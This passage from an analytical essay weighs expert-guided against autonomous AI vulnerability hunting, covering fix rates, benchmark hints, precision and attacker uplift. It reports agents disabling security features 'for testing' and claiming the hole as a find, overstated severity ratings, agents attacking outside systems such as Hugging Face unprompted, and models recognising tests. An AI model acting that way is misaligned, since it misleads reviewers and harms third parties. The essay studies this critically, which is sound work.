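However, Agarwal chose both projects, so if the libfuse result is evidence of Agarwal's good judgement, the Chrome result counts against it. The first campaign on the encryption library OpenSSL also used more than 80 agents and produced no CVE. A second campaign, with a revised method, produced one. Agarwal thinks target selection and the choice of subsystem can be partly automated, but leaves it to people to overrule agents that wrongly reject a flaw.

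Language models can already rank projects. Caleb Gross built a tool that uses a model to sort long lists, such as 2,700 GitHub projects or 3,000 parts of the Linux kernel, and he reports that it consistently puts the items most relevant to security at the top. Like a ranking of files, a ranking of projects may favour code that other hunters have already searched. A fair test would compare how many new flaws hunters find using the tool's ranking with how many they find using an expert's.

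The evidence that expert judgement helps is clearer later in the process. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that identified the cause of a kernel crash by itself but then spent two days failing at one step of a working attack. It kept trying known techniques that a trained expert could have ruled out in advance. After an expert suggested a different part of the kernel to use, the agent completed the remaining steps with some further advice. The expert helped to prove how serious the flaw was, which takes a different skill from guessing where to find one.

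The last assumption is that an expert can share a guess without making the agent overlook everything else. xclow3n's research package is encouraging, because the model also checked three of the package's patterns against the neglected library and correctly ruled them out. The instructions allowed only one pattern at a time, which may have stopped the model from treating the package as a checklist to fill in, the way agents treated the human-curated catalogue. But Thacker and JD found that adding instructions did not stop their agents from accepting the first plausible explanation. Logs that showed what the agents were doing and loops that made them continue worked better.

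### The case for leaving agents alone

The argument for autonomy begins with the scarcity of expert attention, which is real. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic has confirmed vulnerabilities that it hasn't sent to maintainers because neither its own team nor its partners have enough time to process them. In July 2026, Echo asked more than 80 security leaders about their biggest obstacle, and 37% named finding more vulnerabilities than they could fix. Only 11% would spend their next investment on more detection. Echo has an interest in this result because it sells products for the problem, but Anthropic's backlog is consistent with the survey.

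An autonomous hunt still uses expert time for checking, and even correct reports take work when their severity ratings are wrong. Of 27 Mythos Preview findings with CVE numbers, the model rated eight critical, and reviewers upheld only one of those ratings. It overstated severity in 13 of the 27 and understated it in one. In one of the model's reports, an attacker could take control of other users' work, but the maintainers rated the flaw low because the attacker would already need a privileged internal password. Someone who checked the reports in order of the model's severity ratings would have spent time on minor flaws first.

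Autonomy has a stronger claim to success in neglected code, where the flaws that agents find are often easy to see once someone looks. Bajaj and colleagues searched the core of Apple's operating systems by prompting agents with every pairing of a module and a type of bug. One agent found an inverted check directly below a comment explaining what the code was supposed to do. The flaw had been in released software since September 2023, and Apple fixed it in March 2026. An expert could have recognised it at once, but apparently none had read that function looking for bugs.

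Further evidence comes from the roaming agents, which found half of their vulnerabilities outside the core directories, and from the 14 flaws in xclow3n's little-reviewed library. A person chose that library, so a good way to reach neglected code may be for people to pick neglected projects and let agents read them. People with less experience can now do this too. Lbath and colleagues found that 70% of the credits for vulnerabilities published in 2026 went to people who had never received one before, up from 51% in 2025. Few of these records name a tool, so it isn't certain that language models caused the rise.

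Autonomous search also relies on guesses being easy to test, because an agent can then make many bad ones and rule them out itself. In Agarwal's first OpenSSL campaign, more than 80 agents endorsed an encryption flaw that did not exist, including ten whose only job was to review it. Many rounds of argument failed to refute the claim, but a separate agent then disproved it by compiling the software and running three test cases.

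Other kinds of proof still take a lot of work to check. xclow3n had to review every test because the model would sometimes switch off a security feature "for testing" and then report the resulting hole as a discovery. One of Agarwal's agents wrote a test that measured its own behaviour instead of the library's. A person or a better harness has to catch such errors in the proof itself. When no program can check the proof, autonomy mostly shifts the expert's work from choosing targets to checking proofs.

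### Which reports lead to fixes

A discovery protects users only once someone fixes the flaw, so the share of reports that lead to a fix might seem the best measure. Lbath and colleagues compared this share across several programmes. They call a programme "curated" if it sends a few selected reports to outside maintainers, and "bulk" if it sends many.

| Programme | Who or what finds the flaws | Type | Reports | Fixed |
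|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Zero, 2019 to 2021 | Google's researchers | Curated | 376 | 93% |
| Big Sleep | Google's agent | Curated | 87 | 94% |
| FuzzingBrain | A language-model system | Curated | 62 | 58% |
| syzbot | A fuzzer for the Linux kernel | Bulk | 8,387 | 26% |
| Patch the Planet | Trail of Bits, with OpenAI's models | Bulk | 2,118 | 24% |
| Anthropic, after review by a firm | Anthropic's models | Bulk | 1,871 | 25% |
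| Anthropic, sent directly | Anthropic's models | Bulk | 3,216 | 5% |
| XBOW on HackerOne | XBOW's agent | Bulk | 1,060 | 12% |

Maintainers fixed 58% to 94% of curated reports and 5% to 26% of bulk ones. The share fixed varies much more with how people selected and sent the reports than with who or what found the flaws. Google's researchers and Google's agent have almost the same share, and so do a traditional fuzzer and Anthropic's reviewed findings. The table therefore gives little support for the idea that experts choose better targets.

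Even the effect of curation is uncertain. Lbath and colleagues note that the programmes differ in their targets and in the validity, severity and age of their reports. A large company with a security team can fix a flaw faster than a volunteer. The figures also allow different amounts of time for fixes. Maintainers had months or years to deal with Project Zero's reports before the count in February 2022, while some of Anthropic's were probably only weeks old in November 2026. The syzbot figure includes only fixes made within 90 days.

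Anthropic's two groups of reports come closest to a controlled comparison, because the same company's models found the flaws in both. Maintainers fixed five times as large a share of the reports that outside firms had reviewed as of the others. The review may have made the reports more convincing, or the firms may have received the more serious flaws. Either way, the difference did not depend on an expert telling the model where to look.

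In 2026, Chrome's developers fixed bugs in a median of 16 to 26 days when the report named an AI system as the finder, compared with 36 to 45 days for outside reports generally. Companies that search their own code appear to gain more from AI than outsiders do. Vulnerability records that vendors and projects issued for their own software rose 2.8-fold in 2026, while those from third parties rose 1.6-fold. A vendor's engineers know the code and can repair it, so they may be best placed to decide where agents should look and which findings to deal with first.

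### Why the published results are hard to compare

Researchers and companies seldom publish failed hunts or wrong hunches, so every arrangement looks more productive than it is, perhaps guided hunts most of all. Agarwal and xclow3n are unusual in reporting campaigns that produced nothing. Agarwal's failures include the attempts on Chrome and on Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. If Agarwal had left these out, the remaining results would look like strong evidence that an expert with a small subscription can find flaws almost anywhere.

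Models also improve so quickly that two results a few months apart may differ for that reason alone. In August 2026, PentesterLab (2026) described how the company Winfunc had used GLM-5.1 and GLM-5.2 to find six vulnerabilities in the web server NGINX. Earlier versions of Winfunc's harness had needed detailed instructions, but the harness now seemed to matter much less than a few months before. Comparing an unguided hunt from 2025 with a guided one from 2026 would therefore attribute some of the model's progress to the guidance.

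Differences between targets are the biggest obstacle to comparing the arrangements. xclow3n used the same tool and research on two SAML libraries, and got one reportable finding from one and 14 from the other. That gap is larger than almost any difference between arrangements in the published evidence. If an expert picks an easy target and an autonomous agent works on a heavily tested browser, the expert's method will therefore seem far more productive, whether or not it is.

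Whether to correct for differences between projects depends on the question. Researchers have to hold the project fixed to learn whether agents search better with a person's suspicions in the prompt. If they want to know whether people choose projects well, the projects have to differ, because the choice of project is what they are measuring. Neither question can be answered from The HTTP Terminator or Copy Fail, since nobody ran the same search without the expert. In a useful experiment, an expert and a model would each choose ten projects from a pool of, say, 40, and researchers would pick ten at random. The same agents would then search every chosen project twice with the same budget, once with the expert's suspicions and once without. The researchers would publish the failures and the hours the expert spent, along with the flaws found.

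## What benchmarks measure when they supply the location

Without such an experiment, people mostly judge agents by benchmarks. A benchmark's designers know where the bugs in its code are, and the meaning of a score depends on how much they tell the agent about those locations. For example, an agent that scores 70% on isolated functions may be no better than one that scores 10% on whole projects.

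### Three factors in an unaided success

To find and prove a flaw without help, an agent has to reach the right region, recognise the flaw there, and prove that it is real. Reaching the region means reading the flawed code together with whatever else the agent needs to see the problem. The chance of doing all three is a product:

P(success) = P(reach) × P(recognise | reach) × P(prove | reach and recognise)

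The vertical bar means "given". In the file-server example, suppose an agent reads the length check and the conversion function together in 20% of its runs. It notices the clash in 60% of those runs, and when it does, it crashes the server 75% of the time. Its unaided success rate is 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.75, or 9%. If a tester pastes both functions into the prompt, the first factor becomes one and the rate rises to 45%. If the tester also explains the flaw, the second factor becomes one too, and the rate rises to 75%.

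| What the tester supplies | Reach | Recognise | Prove | Score in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The project | Tested | Tested | Tested | 9% |
| The flawed region | Set to one | Tested | Tested | 45% |
| The region and a description of the flaw | Set to one | Set to one | Tested | 75% |

A location hint therefore removes the first factor from the score, as Heelan's short excerpt of kernel code did. Dividing the score without a hint by the score with one recovers that factor (9% ÷ 45% = 20%), though with real data the result is only a rough guide. The flaws an agent reaches unaided are probably the more obvious ones, so it may recognise them more often than the flaws a tester puts in front of it. A hint can also change the agent's behaviour, because a model told that a flaw is present may look harder or report something more readily.

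### EVMbench and its hints

EVMbench tests agents on smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold and transfer money automatically. OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm released it in February 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026), the flaws come from 40 security audits, mostly public competitions in which reviewers race to find problems. Agents have to detect flaws, repair them, or exploit them by draining the money from a contract on a private test blockchain. Cantina's *EVMbench is a line in the sand for onchain security* lists the top score for each task at the release:

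| Task | Flaws | Top score | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | 120 | 45.6% | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Repair | 45 | 41.5% | GPT-5.3-Codex |
| Exploit | 24 | 72.2% | GPT-5.3-Codex |

OpenAI's announcement now gives slightly different figures, with 117 flaws in all and a top exploit score of 71.0%.

Agents exploit more flaws than they detect, even though an agent can hardly exploit a flaw it hasn't found. One possible reason is that the exploit task uses only 24 of the flaws, which may be easier to find. Some of the gap may also come from agents that stop early when asked to detect flaws. OpenAI reports that they sometimes stop after finding one, whereas the task of draining a contract isn't finished until the money is gone.

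The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities* reports that the benchmark's creators also tested hints about a flaw's location, which raised exploit success from 63% to 96% and repair from 39% to 94%. But the hints went well beyond location. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) identifies the model as GPT-5.2 and distinguishes hints about the flaw's mechanism from further hints about the grading.

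| GPT-5.2 | No hints | Mechanism hint | Most hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit | 62.5% | 76.4% | 95.8% |
| Repair | 39% | 90.2% | 94% |

EVMbench concludes that "discovery, not repair or transaction construction, is the primary bottleneck". The repair scores support this. If the mechanism hint sets the first two factors to about one, GPT-5.2 found the flaw by itself in 39 ÷ 90.2, or 43%, of the cases it could repair. For exploitation, though, the same calculation gives 62.5 ÷ 76.4, or 82%. GPT-5.2 lost about 18% of its possible successes by failing to find the flaw, and it still failed at 24% of the attacks when given the mechanism hint. More than half of the rise to 95.8% came from the hints about grading, which presumably helped the agent aim for the right result more than find the flaw.

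The total rise in exploitation is also only eight flaws, from 15 of 24 to 23. When Peng and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 on the same tasks without hints, it scored between 17% and 38%, depending on how much reasoning they allowed. The two teams' scores without hints therefore differed by nearly as much as all the hints added. Peng and colleagues ran most configurations only once and accessed the models through a reseller, which may explain part of the difference.

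### Problems with the answer key

OpenZeppelin (2026), a company that audits smart contracts, examined some of EVMbench's newer flaws and concluded that at least four of those labelled high severity don't exist. One supposed attack relies on a subtraction wrapping round from a negative result to a huge positive number, but the contract uses a version of its programming language that cancels the transaction instead. In another, an attacker supposedly gets two refunds by cancelling an order twice, but the first cancellation erases the name of the order's owner, so the second fails.

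An agent loses a point for reading this code correctly and reporting nothing, and gains one for repeating the auditors' mistake. Four flaws out of 120 can change a detection score by at most 3.3 percentage points. A change that large would reorder the middle of Peng and colleagues' ranking, where eight configurations fall within 2.5 points of one another, but it would not remove Claude Opus 4.6's ten-point lead. All four disputed flaws concern Tempo, a payments blockchain whose code OpenAI added to the competition material, so they are weak evidence of the error rate in the rest. OpenZeppelin also has a commercial interest, because it sells audits and was preparing its own AI product.

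OpenZeppelin also objects that most of the audit reports were public before the models' training cutoffs. EVMbench blocks internet access during the test, but a model may have been trained on the reports. A model that has memorized a report already has a hint about the location, so its score again doesn't measure the first factor.

The benchmark also doesn't measure precision. A language model compares each agent's report with the list of known flaws and awards a point for every match, so an agent could raise its score by reporting everything that looks suspicious. OpenAI acknowledges that it has no reliable way to tell whether an unmatched finding is a false positive or a real flaw that the auditors missed.

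### Twenty-two real thefts

To avoid testing models on reports they might have memorised, Peng and colleagues collected 22 thefts from smart contracts that took place after mid-February 2026, when the models' training had already ended. Claude Opus 4.6 detected 13 (65%) of the 20 exploited flaws for which its run could be graded. All or nearly all of the agents found six of the 22 flaws, and no agent found four of the others.

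The same model detected 47.5% of EVMbench's own flaws. If that score had come mainly from memory, the model would probably have done worse on the new attacks. The comparison isn't exact, because each of the 22 contracts has a single flaw to find, and thieves had already exploited it.

Peng and colleagues then asked five agents to carry out the attacks. Each agent got a copy of the blockchain from just before the theft and six hours to make a profit. None of the 110 attempts succeeded. The agents spent most of their time reading code and checking the state of the blockchain without settling on a plan. Some gave up after several failed transactions, and others couldn't put together the loans, approvals and trades that an attack required.

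Peng and colleagues say this contradicts the claim that discovery is the bottleneck, and for these contracts they are probably right. The same five models made 52 correct detections in the detection test. If each detection gave even a one in ten chance of a working attack, the chance of no successes would be 0.9^52, or about 0.4%. The attack runs were separate, so an agent may have missed a flaw that was detected earlier, but this is unlikely to account for all 52.

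The result does not show that agents could not exploit unfamiliar contracts. Xiao, Killian and colleagues built a benchmark of 405 contracts that attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. On the contracts attacked after the models' training data ended, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 developed attacks worth $4.6 million in total. All three are older than the five models that Peng and colleagues asked to carry out the 22 attacks. The two teams used different contracts and harnesses, and either difference could have affected the results.

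Whether a flaw is harder to find or to prove therefore depends on the target. A missing permission check in a large project may be hard to notice but easy to exploit. An attacker may need days to exploit a flaw that is obvious in the code if doing so requires borrowing from one contract and trading through two others.

All these scores come from models available in early 2026. In April, Nethermind's *AuditAgent on EVMBench* (2026) reported that the company's own tool detected 67% of the flaws, compared with 47% for Claude Opus. Models from late 2026 would probably score higher.

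### Small models and one function

A similar dispute followed Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview in April 2026. Stanislav Fort is the chief scientist of AISLE, which sells an AI system for finding vulnerabilities. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, he tested whether small, cheap models could recognise the flaws that Anthropic had used as examples.

The best-known example was a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that let an attacker take over a machine through its file-sharing service. One function copied credentials from a network message into a 128-byte block of memory without checking that they fit. Fort gave eight models this function, told them the data came from the network, and asked them to look for vulnerabilities. The models had no tools and answered in a single reply. All eight found the flaw, including one that cost $0.11 per million tokens.

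They did much worse on a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD that depends on how very large numbers are compared. Only one of the eight recovered the full explanation, although the prompt included a hint to consider what happens when those numbers wrap round.

Fort set the first factor to one for both flaws, and the prompts helped with the second. He acknowledges this and calls the results an upper limit on what the models would achieve in an autonomous scan. But he argues that a good harness would give the models small excerpts of this kind anyway, as AISLE's system and the Mythos Preview harness do.

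A harness does supply excerpts, but it can't identify in advance which of them contains a flaw. It has to supply thousands of sound ones as well, so whether the output is usable depends on how the model classifies those. Two days after the announcement, a reader tried the repaired version of the FreeBSD function on one of Fort's models, and the model still reported a vulnerability. Fort then ran six of the models three times each on both versions. They found the flaw in all 18 runs on the original code, but five of the six also reported a vulnerability in the repaired code at least once, for a total of 12 false reports in 18 runs.

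### When most regions are sound

False alarms do the most damage when the base rate, the share of regions that contain a flaw, is low, as in the search of the whole file server. Suppose a program has 100 regions, one of them flawed. A model flags a flawed region 80% of the time and a sound one 20% of the time. On average it flags 0.8 flawed regions and 0.2 × 99, or 19.8, sound ones:

precision = 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 19.8) ≈ 4%

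Someone who checks every flag will therefore find one real flaw for about every 26 flags. On a benchmark made up only of flawed regions, the same model would score 80%, and its false alarms would never appear.

Improving the detection rate hardly helps. A model that caught every flaw but still flagged 20% of the sound regions would have a precision of just under 5%. Reducing the false alarms makes a much larger difference:

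| Detection rate | False alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 4% |
| 100% | 20% | 5% |
| 80% | 5% | 14% |
| 80% | 1% | 45% |

Precision would be 1.5% at the rates in Fort's test, where the models flagged every flawed function and two-thirds of the repaired ones. It would probably be higher across a whole program, because a repaired function differs from the flawed one by a single check and so looks far more suspicious than most sound code.

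clearbluejar, who tried AISLE's later scanner on local models, found a precision close to the one in the example. In the first run, the open-weight model Gemma searched about 50 files in the part of the FreeBSD kernel that contained the flaw. The scanner kept 30 findings after its own checks. clearbluejar compared all 30 with the source code, and only one was a real defect, unrelated to the flaw in Anthropic's example.

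### Reading the file instead of the function

Two other companies tested how much of the success depended on isolating the function. Semgrep gave five models eight attempts each to "find the vulnerability in this file" (*Needles and haystacks*, 2026). On the FreeBSD file, the three leading models, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave the right function as their main finding in 2 of 24 attempts. When they received just the function, they recognised the problem in all 24.

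Semgrep says in its summary that none of the models found the flaws without extremely revealing hints. That is fair when the models were given whole files but too harsh when they were given single functions, at least for the FreeBSD flaw. The summary also omits that Claude Opus mentioned the right function in seven of its eight attempts on the whole file, after first naming a different problem.

Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* reports much better results from whole files. Vidoc had the model split each file into chunks, then ran a separate agent on each chunk that could also open other files. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each found the FreeBSD flaw in all three runs. Claude Opus 4.6 also found the OpenBSD flaw in all three, while GPT-5.4 never did. On flaws in the video software FFmpeg and the encryption library wolfSSL, both models came close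 but didn't identify the actual problem.

The two companies' results conflict less than they seem. Both tests started from the right file, but Semgrep asked one model to pick the most important problem in it, while Vidoc's harness made an agent read every chunk. In the FreeBSD file, the flawed function was in chunk 30 of 42. Vidoc doesn't report how many false alarms came from the other 41, so its test measures the first two factors within a file but not precision.

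Vidoc's method would also be expensive to use on a whole project. Scanning one file cost up to $30, and at that price scanning the FreeBSD kernel's 35,000 files could cost about $1 million. Someone would still have to choose which files to scan, or find a cheaper way to read them all.

### AISLE's reply

Fort's *System Over Model* describes a simple scanner that runs three steps on every file, so the model doesn't select its targets. A cheap model first summarizes the file's security, then looks for flaws, and then reviews each finding several times while searching the rest of the code for evidence. Fort ran the scanner on the entire FreeBSD kernel for ten hours with GPT-5.4-nano, the smallest model OpenAI offered at the time. That scan, a scan of OpenBSD and all the related tests cost less than $100 in total.

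The scan produced hundreds of findings. Fort sorted them by the scanner's confidence and used coding assistants to help review the top 30 or 40, several of which were real bugs. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one in the same part of the kernel as Anthropic's example, and the security team began investigating a possible memory flaw about 26 years old. Nobody had pointed the scanner to particular files, so these results are better evidence that small models can find bugs than the test on a single function.

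The reply is weaker on Anthropic's own example. Fort ran the scanner on it with six models, but only on the file that contained the flaw. He argues that this makes no difference because the scanner treats every file separately, so a full scan would handle that file the same way. That is true of the first two factors, but in a full scan the finding also has to rank above hundreds of others before anyone reads it.

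The extra review steps made the models more cautious. The three models that took part in both of Fort's tests found the flaw in the isolated function in 9 of 9 runs, but raised a false alarm on the repaired version in 4 of 9. With the scanner, they found the flaw in 6 of 9 runs and raised a false alarm in 1 of 9. That trade-off is worthwhile for a large program, since the scanner can cheaply rescan files to catch flaws it missed. However, Fort counted only false alarms about this particular flaw, and clearbluejar's 30 findings show how many other false alarms a scan can produce.

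The table gathers the tests of the FreeBSD flaw. The models differ from row to row.

| Test | What the models received | Runs that found the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Fort, first test | The function, with context | 8 of 8 |
| Semgrep, three leading models | The function | 24 of 24 |
| Vidoc Security, two models | The file, in chunks | 6 of 6 |
| Fort, scanner with six models | The file | 13 of 18 |
| Semgrep, three leading models | The file, in one prompt | 2 of 24 |
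| clearbluejar, scanner with two models | About 50 files | 0 of 2 |

clearbluejar's two failures were partly bad luck. In one, Gemma imagined a safety check that the code doesn't contain, but it found the flaw in 17 of 17 later scans of the same file. In the other, a second small model noticed the flaw, but the reviews disagreed and the scanner dropped it. When clearbluejar repeated those reviews, the finding survived 11 times out of 14.

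Repetition did not remove the false alarms, so clearbluejar added a step in which the same model had to show that an attacker could reach the suspicious code. This cut Gemma's findings from 30 to 5 and kept the real flaw in all five tests. A better harness can therefore greatly improve precision without a better model, as Fort argues.

The OpenBSD flaw remains a problem for Fort's case. He reports no scan in which the small models found it, and he says the scanner would miss many of the more complex flaws that AISLE's main product has found. In a later essay, he defends that product by counting public credits. For the April 2026 release of OpenSSL, the maintainers credited AISLE with five vulnerabilities and Anthropic with one of the same five. These credits show that a company can find serious flaws with widely available models and a well-developed system, but not what small models can do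 in a simple scanner. The counts also depend on how long each company searched.

### Leaving the choice to the agent

A benchmark can also leave the choice of target to the agent. *CTFExplorer* (Rani, Milner and colleagues, 2026), previously called CyberExplorer, puts 40 practice web services on one machine. Each service contains a hidden flag, and the agent starts without a list of the services or their flaws. Gemini 3 Pro did best of the six models tested, submitting correct flags for 11 services. The others submitted between 5 and 8.

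The harness chose most of the targets, so these low scores don't show that agents choose targets badly. It scanned the machine, queued every service, and started a team of agents on each in turn with a fixed budget. Four of the six models worked through all 40 services. For them the first factor, at the level of whole services, was close to one, so they must have missed most of the flags after reaching the services. Every service also had a flaw, so no agent could gain anything by recognising a sound service and moving on.

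A stronger test would make half of the 40 services bug-free, give the agent enough budget to examine only ten, and let it decide where to spend that budget. It would also run the same agents on each service separately, as Wiz did with its ten practice websites, to measure how much worse they perform when they have to choose their targets.

The clearest way to separate the factors is to vary the information while keeping the flaws the same. Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *BountyBench*, did this with 40 vulnerabilities for which companies had paid bounties, in 25 real software systems. They used four levels of information:

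- no information about the flaw
- its general category, such as a missing permission check
- the category and the title of the bounty report
- the full report

One title mentions a bug that lets a user delete any organisation's project, which reveals both the region and most of the hypothesis. At every level, the agent has to submit a working attack. When the agent is given no information, an attack generally counts only if it works on the original software and fails on a version with one of the known flaws fixed. This prevents agents from scoring with vague reports, but most flaws missing from the benchmark's list earn no credit.

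The best agent succeeded on 12.5% of the flaws with no information, and the best with the full report succeeded on 67.5%. Those were different agents, so the results for individual agents are more informative:

| Agent | No information | Full report | First ÷ second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custom agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5% | 67.5% | 7% |
| Claude Code | 5% | 57.5% | 9% |
| Codex CLI with o3 | 12.5% | 47.5% | 26% |
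| Custom agent with GPT-4.1 | 0% | 55% | 0% |

The last column estimates the first two factors together. The agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the best at proving flaws, but it found only about one in 14 of those it could have proved. A benchmark that always supplied the report would have ranked it well above Codex CLI, which found more than twice as many flaws unaided. These models date from early 2025, and their percentages are now only of historical interest. The change in ranking still matters, because a company that chose an agent by its score on known flaws could end up with one that is bad at finding flaws on its own.

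Some benchmarks supply the flaw to study proof alone. ExploitBench gives models 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. Anthropic reports that every model it tested could reach or trigger the flaws, but that only models since Claude Opus 4.6 made progress towards a full attack. A high score on ExploitBench is strong evidence about the third factor but no evidence about the first.

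BountyBench also tested a hint that gives no location, the category of each flaw. With this hint, the total value of the bounties that the eight agents earned for detection rose from $9,700 to $18,705. Zhang and colleagues point out that there are fewer than 1,000 such categories, so a program could try each in turn without a person choosing one. This would take up to 1,000 times as many runs, nearly all of them searching for a kind of flaw that isn't there. The base-rate problem would make that hopeless for a model that only writes reports, but it is less serious when every finding must include a working attack.

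## What a discovery shows about autonomous offensive capability

Finding a serious flaw is only part of an attack, and a model can help some attackers much more than others. A company's announcement that its model has found such a flaw therefore doesn't by itself show how dangerous the model would be in an attacker's hands, though many people read it that way. Lbath and colleagues stop at the proof that a flaw is real and leave out what an attacker does next, such as breaking into a network. A model may be better at some of these steps than others. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in one set of exercises run by Irregular, Astra's average success rate was 100% at finding and exploiting flaws but 52% at evading defences.

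### The model alone, the expert and the novice

A discovery could be evidence about what a model does alone, what an expert does with it, or what a novice does with it. The difference between what a person achieves with a model and without it is the model's uplift for that person. Suppose an expert, a novice and an unattended agent each spend a week searching the same ten programs:

| Who searches | Flaws found without the model | Flaws found with it | Uplift |
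|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| Novice | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Unattended agent | | 5 | |

In this example, the novice only starts the agent, while the expert and the agent find more together than either does alone. A different agent that gets stuck every hour would find little by itself and be almost useless to a novice, but it could still save an expert days of reading.

The risk of misuse by skilled attackers depends most on how much an agent helps experts. A group that already finds its own zero-days may not need an agent that works unattended, and may gain more from one that quickly tests the group's suspicions.

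The risk of misuse by unskilled attackers depends on how much a novice can achieve with the model. The model's results alone are a good guide, because a novice can start an unattended agent as easily as an expert can, given access to the model, a harness and enough money. Carlini and colleagues report that engineers at Anthropic with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find a serious vulnerability overnight and had a complete, working attack the next morning. That suggests a large uplift for novices, but engineers at an AI company know far more about software than most people, and Carlini and colleagues don't say how many overnight runs produced nothing.

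The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, advises companies to write threat scenarios that name the attacker and the stages of an attack where AI would help. These details make it easier to see which of the three measurements a scenario requires.

When an agent acts without instructions, no person names its target, so the relevant measure is what the model does alone, including how it chooses targets. Its inclination to attack also matters. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) accordingly treats malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model as separate risks.

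In July 2026, agents under evaluation at OpenAI attacked outside systems without anyone telling them to. The German broadcaster DW reports that the models decided to target Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. In the other hunts described so far, people or their code had chosen the project. The incident shows that agents can choose targets, but not how well they choose. To measure that, researchers would need to know which other systems the agents could have attacked, and compare the agents' choices with an expert's or with random ones.

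A more capable model is not always more inclined to attack. OpenAI later tested whether models would attack decoy systems instead of doing their assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of tests, while the more capable Astra never did. Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, and OpenAI warns that Astra's lack of failures in its tests does not prove that the model will behave reliably elsewhere.

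### Hunts that an expert guided

When a model makes a discovery with an expert's guidance, only unguided runs can test whether it would have failed without that guidance. People who want to play down a discovery sometimes infer from the guidance alone that the model could not have done it by itself. Nobody has published unguided runs for Copy Fail.

OpenAI ran an unguided trial in which Astra had to find unknown flaws in a widely used browser and an operating-system kernel, and turn them into working attacks. OpenAI's security experts could supervise the model for safety and check its results, but they could not give it ideas, expert knowledge or research directions. Astra had the target's source code, working copies of the software, standard tools and web access, and it could direct up to 64 subagents.

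Astra succeeded against the kernel within 12 hours. Its first success against the browser took 29 hours, but the experts then found that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the released version. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, and it did so in another 12 hours. Their request corrected the target but gave no hint about the flaw, so it hardly weakens the result.

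Astra evidently does not need an expert's ideas to break into software of this kind, but the trial doesn't show how much an expert would have added, because OpenAI reports no guided runs on the same targets. An expert might have shortened the 12 hours considerably, or wasted time on a wrong lead. OpenAI says it ran several evaluations of this type, but it describes only these two and does not say how many attempts failed.

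A single unguided success proves that a model can do the task, but a single failure is only weak evidence that it can't. If a model fails *n* independent runs in a row, researchers can rule out, with 95% confidence, only success rates above roughly 3/*n*. Thirty failures rule out rates above about 10%. But an attacker who can pay for a thousand runs can benefit from a success rate of one in a thousand. Ruling out a rate that high would take about 3,000 straight failures, which would cost $60,000 at $20 a run.

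Even good evidence that a model needs guidance can soon go out of date. Carlini and colleagues mention that an outside company got Claude Opus 4.6 to exploit the FreeBSD file-sharing flaw with human guidance. The newer Mythos Preview exploited the same flaw without any guidance.

### Hunts that the model ran itself

The opposite mistake is to assume that a hunt was autonomous because the model found the flaw. Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview had found nearly all of its vulnerabilities "entirely autonomously, without any human steering". The technical account by Carlini and colleagues is more precise, and says that nobody intervened after the initial prompt. By then, people had already made several choices:

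- They had chosen the projects, with an emphasis on critical software such as operating systems and browsers.
- They had decided to concentrate on memory flaws, partly because their own experience with such flaws let them check the findings efficiently.
- They had built the harness that assigned each agent a file.

In some of the browser hunts, the model found the bug and built the first version of the attack on its own, and people then worked with it to make the attack more serious.

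How much these choices matter depends on how easily an attacker could make them. Someone who wants to attack a particular company already knows which software to search. A harness takes skill to build, but other people can copy it and use it on any number of projects. But few people know the Linux kernel well enough to form an original suspicion like Taeyang Lee's.

A hunt in which people supplied only the project and a simple harness is strong evidence about deliberate misuse, even though it was not fully autonomous. It is weaker evidence about agents acting without instructions, because nobody would choose the project for them.

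### What one prompt leaves out

A claim that one prompt was enough can be true but misleading about the effort involved. In the OpenBSD search, the prompt was a paragraph that essentially asked the model to find a vulnerability, but the team had chosen OpenBSD as the target, and its harness used the prompt about a thousand times.

The cost of the discovery depends on which of those runs one includes:

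| What the figure covers | Model cost | What it is useful for |
|---|---|---|
| The run that found the most serious flaw | Under $50 | Describing that run in hindsight |
| An average run | Under $20 | Estimating the cost of another attempt |
| All thousand runs | Under $20,000 | Estimating the cost of a similar search |
| All thousand runs, divided by 40 findings | Under $500 | Estimating the cost of a typical finding |

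Carlini and colleagues say the search produced several dozen other findings, and the last row is based on an assumed total of 40. The thousand runs cost roughly 400 times as much as the successful one, if both costs were close to their upper limits.

The $50 figure is a reasonable forecast only for someone who already knows where to look, and only if most runs on that file succeed. Another 20 runs on the same file would cost at most about $1,000 and would show whether the discovery was lucky. The $50 figure becomes more relevant once maintainers publish a fix, because the fix reveals where the flaw was. Until then, an attacker who wants a flaw this serious should expect to pay for a whole search. One who would accept a lesser flaw could probably stop sooner.

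The $20,000 appears to cover only the use of the model. If each finding took one person a day to check, 40 findings would take eight working weeks. The team's searches of other projects cost extra, including about $10,000 for several hundred runs on FFmpeg. A fair estimate of the cost of finding a flaw like this one should include any similar searches that found nothing comparable.

The choice of which results to publish can also mislead readers. Carlini and colleagues describe three new flaws at length out of the thousands they report. Fewer than 1% of the total had been fully patched, which limited what they could safely discuss, so readers can't assume that the three are typical.

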